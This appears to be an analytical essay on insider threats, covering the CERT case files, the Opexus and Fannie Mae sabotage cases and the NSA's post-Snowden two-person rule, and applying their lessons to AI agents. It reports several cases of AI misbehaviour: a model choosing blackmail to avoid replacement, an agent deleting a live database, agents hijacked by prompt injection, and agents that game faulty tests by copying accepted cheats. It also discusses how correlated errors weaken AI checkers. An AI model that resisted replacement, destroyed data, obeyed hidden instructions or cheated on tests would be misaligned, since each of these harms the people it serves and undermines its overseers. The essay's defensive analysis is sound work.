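Contractors look more than twice as dangerous as employees per post, but less than a quarter as dangerous per person. Among posts with administrator rights, employees are the greater risk. The last row is the relevant one for a firm deciding whether to give an administrator's post to a contractor, and the second row is the relevant one for a manager deciding how much to suspect a particular new contractor. CERT's files contain the eight and the two but none of the other numbers, so they neither support nor refute the executives' belief.

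The same problem affects comparisons within the files. Contractors and consultants were 8% of the saboteurs that Keeney and colleagues studied across all sectors, but 18% of the insiders that Kowalski and colleagues studied in IT and telecommunications. The difference may only reflect IT companies hiring more contractors.

The incidents are also a skewed sample, because somebody had to detect each one and usually take it to court. Cummings and colleagues list reasons why victims don't prosecute, including the cost, the mild sentences and the bad publicity. It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the contractors' share. A company might quietly end a contract where it would have prosecuted an employee, or it might prosecute a contractor more readily than one of its own managers. A contractor who steals once and leaves may also escape notice.

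More recent figures don't settle the matter. The security vendor Syteca cites a 2025 survey in which 77% of cybersecurity professionals placed third-party vendors among the highest-risk insiders, but this figure reflects opinion, as the executives' lower one did. Swif's *Insider Threat Statistics for 2026* (2026), another vendor's page, repeats Verizon's finding that third parties were involved in 30% of breaches, double the previous year's share. That finding doesn't measure dishonesty among contractors, because third parties include suppliers that hackers have broken into. CERT has since developed a standard format for recording and sharing insider cases, according to GovEvents' *New Data Exchange Standard Eases Insider Incident Data Collection*. The format could bring in incidents that never reached a court, but calculating a rate would still require organisations to report how many contractors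 they employ and what access those contractors have.

### Long service and clean records

In the fraud cases that Cummings and colleagues could date, insiders had been employed for more than five years on average before their first known theft, and the victim took almost 32 months more to notice. Miller also gives about five years to the first theft, and 42 months to detection. The long gap before the first theft suggests that short service is not the main danger, and it fits Martin and Mercer's observation that most known insiders turned after joining.

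An average delay of five years between hiring and the start of theft doesn't show that people become more dangerous the longer they stay. The average would be the same if everyone stayed for exactly ten years and the few thieves were equally likely to start in any of them. In that case, five years without theft would not help an employer predict whether someone would steal in the sixth. The data are consistent with this pattern but can't establish it.

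There is better evidence that long service makes each fraud more expensive. *Fraud at the Top* (2018), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), compared offenders who had served up to five years with those who had served six or more. The longer-serving group caused larger median losses at every level of authority. ACFE suggests they knew the gaps in their employers' controls better.

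Cummings and colleagues describe two frauds from the CERT files. In the first, an accountant had performed so well that her employer put her in sole charge of two clients' accounts, removing the colleague who might have noticed the fraud. She invented an employee on one client's payroll and paid herself through it for six years, taking more than $100,000. In the second, a vice president at a credit union began charging personal expenses to his company card soon after he was hired. He covered cash advances with invoices he had made himself, and later paid his wife's company for services it never provided. He had the card because of his position, not because of a good record there. In both cases, an independent check of the payments would have been useful, however long the employee had worked there.

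Vetting might have flagged some insiders before they started work. Keeney and colleagues found that 30% of saboteurs had a previous arrest, and Kowalski and colleagues found 38% in their IT cases. Neither group reported how many harmless colleagues had been arrested, so it is unclear how useful arrest records are as a warning.

### CERT's advice on contractors

Weiland and colleagues make eight recommendations, several of which concern the partner firm more than the individual worker. They advise an organisation to confirm that the partner's safeguards are at least as good as its own, that the partner vets its staff to a similar standard, and that the contract restricts subcontracting. They also say it should know who handles its data and log where sensitive material goes.

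The Software Engineering Institute describes a case in which a document-imaging firm received a technology company's trade secrets to copy before a lawsuit. An overworked employee at the firm informally hired a relative to help, and the relative posted the secrets online, at a cost of about $25 million. Neither the firm nor the technology company knew that the relative had access.

The remaining advice is that organisations should enforce separation of duties however urgent a task is, which would have closed the expedited-claims route. They should avoid raising false hopes of permanent employment, and should remove a contractor's access when they refuse the contractor a permanent job or end the contract. The contract should also require the contractor firm to report when key employees leave, since one government agency's systems went down for 12 hours after a firm dismissed an administrator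 without telling the agency.

Successive editions of CERT's general guide have included business partners in their list of practices. According to ISTARI, the 2022 edition has 22 practices and calls business partners "trusted external entities". Silowash and colleagues say that widely accepted practices could have prevented many of the attacks they examined. That is plausible, but they were judging in hindsight, about organisations that had already been attacked. Without a comparison group of organisations that avoided an attack, it is difficult to tell how much any single practice reduces the risk.

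### What carries over to AI agents

Some security professionals already class AI agents as insiders alongside contractors. Security Magazine quotes one of them, Rex Booth of the identity-security company SailPoint. For agents, the most useful parts of the files are the descriptions of access and procedures. In 71% of the fraud cases that Cummings and colleagues studied, the offender used authorised access or a non-technical way around the rules. An agent could do the same without a dishonest purpose. If an operator tells it to clear a backlog of claims, it may choose the expedited route because it is the fastest. A mandatory second approval would stop a bad payment whether or not fraud was intended.

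The audit in the claims case worked because it traced the false claims to one of ten accounts. If fifty instances shared a login, the same audit would lead only to the login, so each instance needs its own identity. An agent that passes its task and credentials to a second agent unknown to the principal closely resembles the case of the relative at the imaging firm. A contract can forbid a partner firm from doing this, but the better safeguard for an agent is a credential that works only for the instance that received it.

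Spending limits and audits need adjusting for agents. Cummings and colleagues warn about thefts that stay below a threshold, such as the $10,000 above which a manager must approve a transaction. Fifty instances of an agent could each stay below that limit and together spend nearly $500,000, so the limit should apply to their total. Audits caught 41% of the frauds in that study, and software caught only 6%. But the claims processor took months to submit her sixty claims, and an agent could submit that many in minutes, long before a routine audit.

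CERT's findings on grievance are much less useful for agents. Keeney and colleagues found that 85% of saboteurs held a grievance beforehand, and that 80% had already drawn attention through behaviour such as lateness or arguments with colleagues. A manager can watch for these signs in a contractor, but an agent doesn't arrive late, have debts or have a job to resign from. The contrived test in which a model chose blackmail to avoid being replaced is a reason not to dismiss motive entirely, but it doesn't give managers comparable warning signs.

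Outsiders can also recruit an agent more easily than a person. Cummings and colleagues describe a criminal who offered a bank's branch manager $1,000 for each customer account. The manager refused at first and gave in only after his father persuaded him. A sentence hidden in a file may be enough to recruit an agent that is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection.

The risk from agents is easier to measure because an operator can log every run and its privileges. The retailer with 10,000 runs a day could calculate the rates that CERT can't, provided it counted only the runs with the privileges needed to cause the harm. Two harmful exports in a day would be 0.02% of all runs, but if only 20 runs had permission to export, the rate among them would be 10%.

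## The Opexus deletions and the removal of access

CERT advises organisations to remove a contractor's access when they end the contract. On 18 February 2025 Opexus, a Washington software company that handles records for more than 45 US federal agencies, dismissed two brothers but removed only one brother's access. Prosecutors say the other deleted about 96 government databases within about an hour.

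Twins Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked as engineers at Opexus, Muneeb from October 2023 and Sohaib from March 2024. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a republished Bloomberg investigation, reports that they had access to two of the company's systems. Agencies used one to manage audits and investigations and the other to process requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

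### From dismissal to deletion

The approximate times below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), in which prosecutors call Opexus "Company-1". The entries are allegations, and the convictions that followed do not prove every one.

| Time on 18 February 2025 | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus has just dismissed both brothers. It disables Sohaib's Windows account and his connection to the company network |
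| 4:55 | Sohaib tries to get in and fails. Muneeb gets in and tells him so |
| 4:56 | Muneeb locks other users out of an agency's database and deletes it |
| 4:58 | He deletes a live database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) |
| 4:59 | He asks an AI tool how to clear system logs after deleting databases |
| 5:52 | The deletions end, at about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 | He copies 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to a USB drive |

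That is an average of one database every 35 seconds. Other accounts differ in the details. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated for a law firm, counted just over 30 deleted databases, and the Justice Department has also written that the deletions took several hours. Bloomberg reports that the first deletions happened during the dismissal meeting, which would fit the indictment if the meeting continued after the brothers learned they were being dismissed.

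Opexus's internal report found that the brothers had kept administrative access during "offboarding", the steps a company takes when someone leaves. The company later admitted mishandling the dismissals and retrained its human resources staff. That doesn't explain why somebody closed Sohaib's account on time but missed Muneeb's.

To remove all of the access, Opexus would have had to ask its customers to cancel an identity card issued by a government agency and access to a laptop that DHS owned. Two days later, prosecutors allege, Muneeb tried at least three times to get into the laptop. He then drove to Texas with the card.

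Sohaib also emailed dozens of federal employees that evening, claiming that everyone at Opexus used the same username and password to access the databases. He had an obvious grudge, but the FBI looked into the claim. If he was right, closing one person's account would not have locked out anyone who remembered the shared password.

### What came back, and what the courts decided

Opexus says it helped its customers restore data, but its own investigation found that some of it was permanently lost. Several agencies told people who had filed FOIA requests in the four days from 14 February that their requests were lost. That gap would be consistent with restoring from a backup made around 14 February, although the agencies mentioned only a "data failure". At the Export-Import Bank, the outage affected every request filed between 18 February and 18 March. In February 2026, a year after the deletions,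 Bill Cassidy, the chairman of the Senate HELP Committee, asked Opexus whether it had recovered the databases.

Both brothers signed plea agreements on 15 April 2026. Muneeb pleaded guilty that day to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. His plea doesn't cover a separate charge of stealing tax information on at least 450 people, which remains an allegation.

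Sohaib backed out of pleading guilty partway through his hearing, when the judge asked whether he was doing so by his own choice and he answered "no". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) explains that prosecutors could still use the statement of facts he had signed, because the plea agreement took effect on signature and he had waived the right to keep the statement out. On 7 May a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms. He faces up to 21 years in prison. The court had set his sentencing for 9 September. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but does not specify which brother it is for.

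### Convictions outside the seven-year window

The brothers did have a closely relevant track record. In 2015 both pleaded guilty to conspiring to hack into government computers while working as federal contractors. Sohaib had taken passport and visa information from State Department systems, including that of an agent investigating him. Muneeb was sentenced to three years and three months in prison and Sohaib to two years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*.

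Opexus ran a seven-year background check on each brother before hiring him, a company spokesperson says in CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins accused of insider breach*. Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023, so his check reached back only to October 2016, a year after his sentencing. He was probably still in prison then, and a careful look at his work history might have revealed a gap even though a search for recent convictions missed his case. CyberScoop points out that anyone could have found the case by searching for either brother's name online.

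The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, found the convictions in a deeper check of Sohaib before he was to work with its inspector general's data, and its officials warned Opexus about both brothers. When Opexus dismissed them, Muneeb had worked there for more than sixteen months. Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus had hired him on the understanding that his security clearances would come through, and had moved him from task to task when they didn't. If that is true, Opexus gave him work before it knew whether he could be trusted with it.

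Opexus now checks the past ten years of an applicant's background. A check that long would have found both brothers' convictions when it hired them, but would miss the same convictions in somebody who applied today. A longer window could exclude more people with old convictions, most of whom presumably do not reoffend. Muneeb had worked for a major bank and a defence contractor since leaving prison.

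The brothers' more recent conduct gave Opexus little warning. On 1 February, seventeen days before the dismissals, Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the EEOC and gave it to Muneeb. Sohaib was convicted of password trafficking for this. Mandiant, which examined the brothers' actions after the deletions, reported no evidence of other malicious activity.

By the afternoon of 18 February, though, vetting no longer mattered, because Opexus knew about the convictions and had decided to dismiss both men. It only had to close Muneeb's account before telling him he was dismissed.

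### Fannie Mae, 2008

The mortgage-finance company Fannie Mae had made a similar mistake in October 2008. It dismissed Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contract engineer who looked after its servers in Maryland, on the afternoon of 24 October, but left his access open until that evening. In those hours he hid destructive code inside a routine program and set it to run on 31 January 2009. Prosecutors said it would have spread through the company's network and destroyed its data, including mortgage records. Another engineer found the code by chance five days after the dismissal. A jury convicted Makwana in 2010, and he received 41 months in prison.

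At Opexus the damage began within minutes and could continue only while Muneeb was connected. Makwana's code would have run 99 days after he had lost all access. Closing his account in the afternoon would have stopped him, but the code was already in place when it was closed that evening. Someone who expects to be dismissed could plant such code weeks ahead, so an organisation also needs to review what a departing administrator has changed.

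Copied credentials can also keep working after the person who copied them loses access. Prosecutors say Muneeb took about 5,400 usernames and passwords from Opexus's network and was still using them on victims' airline accounts in December 2025. Each password would work until the victim or the service holding the account changed it.

### Ending an agent's access

The anger in these cases has no clear counterpart in an AI agent, but the problem of removing access is the same. An agent may hold credentials from several organisations, read other people's passwords while it works, and leave scheduled jobs running when it finishes. Somebody then has to cancel the credentials, change the passwords and check the scheduled jobs. An employer does this once for each person, when they leave, but the retailer with fifty instances might have to do it fifty times in a single morning.

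*Revocation*, which means cancelling a credential or permission, is easy to overlook when an actor has *standing access*, permission that stays in force between tasks until someone removes it. Muneeb's standing access outlasted his job because nobody removed it. Under *just-in-time access*, a system issues permission for one task or action, and the permission then expires. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) proposes that agents hold no credentials between tasks. If the retailer's data team then forgets about a finished agent, the mistake does much less harm because the agent loses its access by default.

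The credential is often a token that carries an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. The database can check both quickly because it doesn't need to contact the issuer. But the issuer then can't cancel a token early unless the database also checks a list of cancelled tokens. Without that list, the data team may have to wait as long as the token's full lifetime for a revocation to take effect. Very short lifetimes reduce this wait, but if tokens last ten minutes and the issuing system breaks down, every agent stops work within ten minutes.

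Expiry also achieves little if renewal is automatic. Suppose Opexus had used ten-minute tokens and had closed Muneeb's account at 4:50, along with his brother's. A token issued just before then would have worked until 5:00. Starting at 4:56, he could have deleted about seven databases at his average pace, still including the DHS database, instead of all 96. But staff overlooked his account, so even with ten-minute tokens he could have collected a new one every ten minutes and deleted all 96. The retailer's system should therefore renew an agent's token only while the agent has an open task, and someone other than the agent should decide when the task is closed.

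The agent also has to prove that it is entitled to a new token. If it does this with a password stored on its machine, that password is another long-lived secret that can be stolen. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard that Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend for agents, avoids this by identifying the running program. In SPIRE, the standard's reference software, a helper on each machine inspects the program requesting an identity. For example, it may check the packaged software from which the program started against a list that the operator has registered. If it finds a match, the program receives a signed identity, which by default lasts an hour as a certificate or five minutes as a token.

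SPIFFE leaves two gaps for the retailer. All fifty instances start from the same packaged software, so they would share one identity unless the data team registered them in a way that distinguished them. And an agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a customer record can still renew its identity, because it is still the registered program.

### Sub-agents and abandoned accounts

An agent can also start other agents and hand them parts of its task. If it gives each sub-agent a copy of its token, the data team can't cut off one agent without cutting off all of them. If each sub-agent gets a separate token, cancelling the parent's may leave the sub-agents' tokens working. For example, a parent whose token runs from 2:00 to 2:10 could obtain a ten-minute token for a sub-agent at 2:08. If the team cancels the parent's token at 2:09, the sub-agent can carry on until 2:18. If each sub-agent can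 obtain a token for another before its own expires, access could continue indefinitely.

The issuer can prevent this by refusing to issue any token that lasts longer, or allows more, than the one used to request it. The sub-agent's token would then expire at 2:10. To stop the sub-agent sooner, the issuer needs a record of which agent delegated to which, so that it can cancel every token derived from the parent's. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a model called ARIA that records each delegation as a separate relationship, with cryptographic proof. They add that organisations rarely verify trust between agents in this way.

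Security staff call an account orphaned if it still works after its project has closed or its owner has left. The retailer, for example, may finish tidying its database in March and find in October that the agent's login still opens it. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that machine identities, which include agents, keys and automated accounts, outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. At that ratio, a company with 500 staff would have 40,000 machine identities, and one person who spent five minutes on each would need nearly two years of full-time work.

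The first pass therefore has to be automatic. A program can list every non-human account and flag any that lacks a current owner or an open project. It can also flag accounts that have not been used for 60 days, but disuse is a poor reason to delete one, since an agent that prepares the annual financial statements is idle for most of the year. Disabling a flagged account is safer than deleting it, because staff can switch it back on if something breaks. Given what happened at Fannie Mae, it would also be sensible to list the scheduled jobs and new keys that each agent created. There will be far fewer abandoned accounts to find if every account is set up to expire unless a named employee extends it.

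### A 90-day key and a ten-minute token

Suppose one of the retailer's instances writes its credential into a log file, and a thief finds it at once. The credential lets the thief read, edit and delete any of the 200,000 customer records. The thief copies 500 records a minute, just slowly enough to avoid the retailer's alarm. The last column shows a token that covers only the 4,000 records assigned to that instance and doesn't allow deletion.

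| | 90-day key | Ten-minute token | Ten-minute token with narrow scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest possible use | 129,600 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Records the thief can copy | All 200,000, in 6 hours 40 minutes | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| If the thief finds it a day later | It still works | It has expired | It has expired |
| Can the thief delete the whole table? | Yes | Yes | No |

The ten-minute token cuts the theft from the whole table to 2.5% of it, or to nothing if the thief takes longer than ten minutes to find the log. The comparison slightly overstates the loss from a leaked key, because the data team might notice the leak and cancel the key. If they did so after an hour, the thief would have copied 30,000 records.

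The token protects less well if all fifty instances write to the same log. A thief who used fifty broad tokens at once could copy the entire table in eight minutes without any single token setting off the alarm, so the alarm should apply to the instances' combined total, as a spending limit should. A short token lifetime also does little to stop a thief who has taken over the machine the agent runs on, because the thief can request new tokens just as the agent does.

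### When the damage takes seconds

The bottom row of the table shows the main objection to relying on expiry. The PocketOS agent destroyed a live database in nine seconds, and a ten-minute token would have been valid throughout. Muneeb made his first deletion about a minute after connecting. Even shorter-lived tokens don't solve this, because a token that lasts long enough to send one useful command also lasts long enough to send a destructive one.

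Short-lived credentials do little to limit the harm from an agent that makes a mistake during its task. They protect against later misuse, by a thief or by an agent that should have stopped. To limit harm during the task, the retailer needs to limit the agent's access to what the task requires and have a way to undo what the agent does.

A token limited to web domains would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. Narrow scope protects the retailer less completely. The token in the last column can't delete records, but an agent needs permission to edit them in order to tidy them, and replacing 4,000 names and addresses with blanks would in effect delete them. The database should therefore keep earlier versions of edited records as well as copies of deleted ones.

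With reversible deletion, a delete command hides the data, and the system erases it only after a waiting period. Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, now waits 48 hours. The credential that deletes data must not also be able to shorten the wait or erase the hidden data early. Three minutes after his first deletion, Muneeb, who had administrative access, was asking how to erase the logs, so he would presumably have looked for a way to make the deletions permanent too. The wait must also be long enough for somebody to notice the deletion. A 48-hour wait that begins on a Friday evening ends on Sunday evening, before most staff are back at work.

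Keeping deleted data for a waiting period takes up storage, and a customer who has asked the retailer to erase their details has to wait a little longer. The service may also be down until someone restores the data. The car-rental firms that relied on PocketOS would have had an outage even if Railway had kept a perfect copy. These drawbacks seem small compared with losing a database.

Some actions can't be undone. The retailer can hold payments and emails in a queue for an hour before they go out, but that doesn't work for reading, because an agent needs to see a record to tidy it. If the thief copies the 4,000 records in the last column, the retailer will still have to tell 4,000 customers that somebody has their details.

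## The NSA after Snowden and the two-person rule

Once someone has copied a secret, nobody can undo it. In June 2013 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, learned that a contractor, Edward Snowden, had copied a vast number of its classified documents and given some to journalists. One of its remedies was a *two-person rule*, a form of separation of duties that requires a second authorised person to take part in or approve an action.

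### What Snowden could reach, and the checks he passed

The most detailed official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). Snowden moved to Hawaii in March 2012 to work for the NSA contractor Dell as a systems administrator, someone who keeps an organisation's computers running. By the committee's account, he began copying files in bulk that July. In late March 2013, about ten weeks before the first newspaper story, he left that job to become an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton.

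Snowden's job included moving large numbers of files between servers, so his copying set off no alert for unusual traffic. He used two ordinary download tools that the NSA provided for administrators. He also searched colleagues' personal network drives and asked several colleagues for their credentials so that he could reach files his own account could not. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said the role also gave Snowden access to thumb drives, according to DVIDS's *Alexander*, a military news report. Another administrator noticed that Snowden's drive was unusually full and asked why. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties, and the matter seems to have ended there.

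Snowden had passed the checks for this work. He obtained a Top Secret clearance and passed a polygraph in 2005, and he joined the CIA in 2006. When he applied to an NSA contractor in 2009, the NSA checked the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database and found nothing against him. About three weeks later, an entry that is redacted in the published review appeared in the database, but the NSA received no alert. The CIA refused him access as a contractor in 2010 because of that entry, yet he kept his clearance and later took the Hawaii job. A reinvestigation in 2011 also found nothing, but the investigators hadn't spoken to his CIA supervisors, and their only character references were his mother and his girlfriend.

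Better vetting might have kept Snowden out, although the committee says it is unclear whether the NSA would have acted on the entry in 2009. By 2012 he had a long record, but the people deciding on his access saw only part of it.

Much of the review is disputed. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden and other critics vehemently deny its conclusions, including the suggestion that workplace quarrels motivated him more than moral doubts. The committee didn't interview Snowden or his co-workers. For the co-workers' accounts, it relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with them. The review's summary states flatly that Snowden never earned a high-school equivalency diploma, but a footnote mentions an associate who claims to have seen records showing that he did. The account of how he copied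 the files rests largely on the NSA's own forensic work, which outsiders can't check.

A two-person rule would have applied whatever Snowden's motives were. If every transfer to a thumb drive had needed a colleague's approval, a whistleblower, a spy and an administrator making a mistake would all have needed it.

### Forty reforms and an audit

Alexander announced that administrators could access or move key information only with a second administrator present, and that no one could enter a server room alone. Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes a news report that put the number of sites to fix at about 15,000. The Washington Times (2013) reported Alexander's estimate that the NSA had about 1,000 systems administrators. He soon said he would cut around 90% of them through automation, according to ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators*.

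These plans became part of a programme of 40 reforms called Secure-the-Net. In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven reforms that concerned privileged users, who have more access than ordinary work requires. The auditors visited four sites.

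| Reform | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different access | Done |
| Count the administrators | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done. Server racks stood unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Partly done. Some high-risk users were exempt |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not effective |
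| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective. The number rose |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective. The number rose |

The last two failures began with bad records. Before the leak, the NSA had tracked privileged users in a spreadsheet it kept by hand, which it could no longer produce for the auditors. The list of people allowed to move data on removable media was corrupted. The NSA made those people reapply, which gave it a reliable count for the first time. It then reported that count as a reduction from an earlier estimate it could not support. Over the next twelve months, it approved more people.

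The NSA replied that it had acted under urgent pressure and that no single measure could remove the risk. The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted both points but said the agency should still have planned how to measure whether each reform worked. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reports that the NSA's inspector general found the two-person rule still improperly implemented in data centres and equipment rooms, and Defense One (2019) reports the same weakness.

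Even perfect control over who entered the server rooms, which is what the auditors were checking, might not have stopped Snowden. The House Intelligence Committee describes him copying files from a desk. After he changed jobs, he drove twenty minutes back to his old desk outside working hours because his new one lacked the type of workstation he needed. The committee thought that two-person control over transfers to removable media, also among the 40 reforms, would have prevented him from taking the files or greatly reduced how many he took. A two-person rule has to cover the harmful action itself, because restricting entry to a room does little to prevent an action that people can carry out from elsewhere.

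### The cost of a second person

Schneier writes in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person control can double personnel costs. Giving each of the NSA's 1,000 administrators a partner would have required 1,000 more people with the clearance and skill to understand what they were watching. If only a tenth of each administrator's hours had required a partner, the NSA would have needed about 100 more people. Most of the saving comes from deciding which actions are dangerous enough to need two people, the sort of risk assessment that the auditors found the NSA had not made before it began.

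The rule also slows down even routine tasks, so IT departments rarely use it, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*. A lone administrator on a night shift can't repair a failed server until a colleague arrives. The NSA told its auditors that its priorities shifted daily with world events. Many of its administrators also worked for outside firms, since the government had outsourced much of its IT about 14 years earlier, according to DVIDS's *NSA Director*.

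These costs may look small beside those of the leak. The House committee estimated that the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars limiting the damage and would eventually spend billions. But an organisation has to pay for the second person every year, without knowing whether it would otherwise have had a leak.

Cutting the number of administrators makes the two-person rule easier to staff, because fewer people need partners. The NSA's plan to automate their work also moves their privileges to software, so the agency would have had to control whoever could change that software. An organisation that gives the same work to AI agents has to control the agents as well.

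### Two checkers who miss the same thing

Separation of duties limits harm even when nobody knows which people are trustworthy. Suppose one administrator in a hundred would steal files if given the chance. If the NSA pairs administrators at random and both must agree to a transfer, about one pair in 10,000 consists of two thieves. This assumes that one person's dishonesty is unrelated to the other's. If thieves can choose their partners, or one can borrow the other's login, the protection largely disappears. Snowden's colleagues gave him their credentials, so a rule that required only two logins might have let him approve his own transfers.

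Shared error is likely to be the more common problem for AI agents. Suppose one of the retailer's agents proposes deletions from the customer database and a second agent must approve them. Each agent misses a harmful deletion with probability p. The correlation r between their misses is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both agents always miss the same cases.

By definition, the covariance of the misses is the chance that both occur minus p². The correlation is that covariance divided by p(1 − p), the variance of each miss. Rearranging gives the chance that both agents miss a harmful deletion:

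p² + r·p(1 − p)

| Correlation r | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 0.40% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.00% |

If each agent's miss rate p is 10% and their misses are independent, the second agent catches 90% of what the first one missed. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, it catches only 36%. Independence matters more as the agents get better. When each misses 1%, adding an independent second check lowers the rate of joint misses to 0.01%, while adding one with a correlation of 0.6 lowers it only to about 0.6%.

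Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the same formula for two checkers with different error rates. The first term becomes p₁p₂, and the second becomes r times the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂). A more independent checker can therefore be a worse choice if it makes more mistakes.

### How often models share their errors

Researchers have measured how much models' errors overlap, though mostly on questions with known answers rather than on actions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company. It was also greater between more accurate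 models, even when they came from different companies, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

That 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, so it is not the r in the formula. Kohli (2026) measured r itself in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The highest was between models from rival developers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

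Kohli converts the average correlation, r, into a number of independent votes using k/(1 + (k − 1)r) for k judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 amount to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if they had been independent.

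People did better, with the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 votes on this and two similar datasets. But the comparison favors people, because the majority view of 100 people defined the right answers, so a misconception that most people share would not have counted as an error. The sentences were also hard to judge, and the models disagreed with the human majority on roughly a third of them. A mistake such as deleting a live database is often easier to recognize. Still, even on the sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 votes.

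Buying the second model from another developer seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge the same claims, and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

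The models in a larger panel can also all fail together more often than expected. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines 67 models and finds that, on open-ended questions, including maths and coding, all of them failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs would suggest. The models' confidence may not expose shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds that GPT and Claude models tended to be confident when they chose the same wrong answer, though the sample had only 46 questions.

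A panel of checkers is more useful if any one of them can stop an action than if they decide by majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If any objection sent the question to a lawyer, the lawyer would see nearly all of the majority's mistakes, but also many false alarms. If 15 checkers each independently objected to 5% of harmless actions, together they would hold up 54% of those actions.

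None of these figures is for two instances of the same model, which is the easiest pair to set up. Two instances with the same prompt and material presumably have a higher correlation than any pair above. An attacker can push the correlation close to 1 by hiding an instruction in a file that both instances read.

### When agents see one another's work

Errors can also spread quickly between agents while they work, as Vaid shows. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish honestly. In the team conditions, an agent could open a file that showed its teammates' code, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

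The 94% cheating rate comes from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, whose agents cheated that often after a teammate's cheat was accepted. They cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone and in 4% when the file held only honest work. If two agents each cheat 7% of the time independently, both will cheat in about 0.5% of cases. If each cheats 94% of the time, both will cheat in at least 88% of cases, whatever the correlation between them.

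Other models reacted less strongly. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of gpt-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and one type of task, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so these rates can't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary use.

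Agents appear to treat the label "accepted" partly as permission. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. One sentence saying that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, although they could see no example of cheating. But the file also showed the agents how to cheat, which may explain why so many copied work that was unlabeled or marked as rejected.

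One result favours using copies as reviewers. When Vaid had gpt-5.6-luna review submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although the same model readily copied cheats when it was programming. As a reviewer, it was judging the code and had no failing test of its own to get past. A copy may therefore review code reasonably well even if it would copy cheats as a fellow programmer. However, the cheats were fairly obvious in the code, and a reviewer might be worse at catching a subtle mistake that it would have made itself.

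Agents copied even rejected cheats, but they did so less when honest agents warned them, especially if the warning came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. The retailer should therefore let an agent report a suspicious merge before it is final, and send the report to every other instance.

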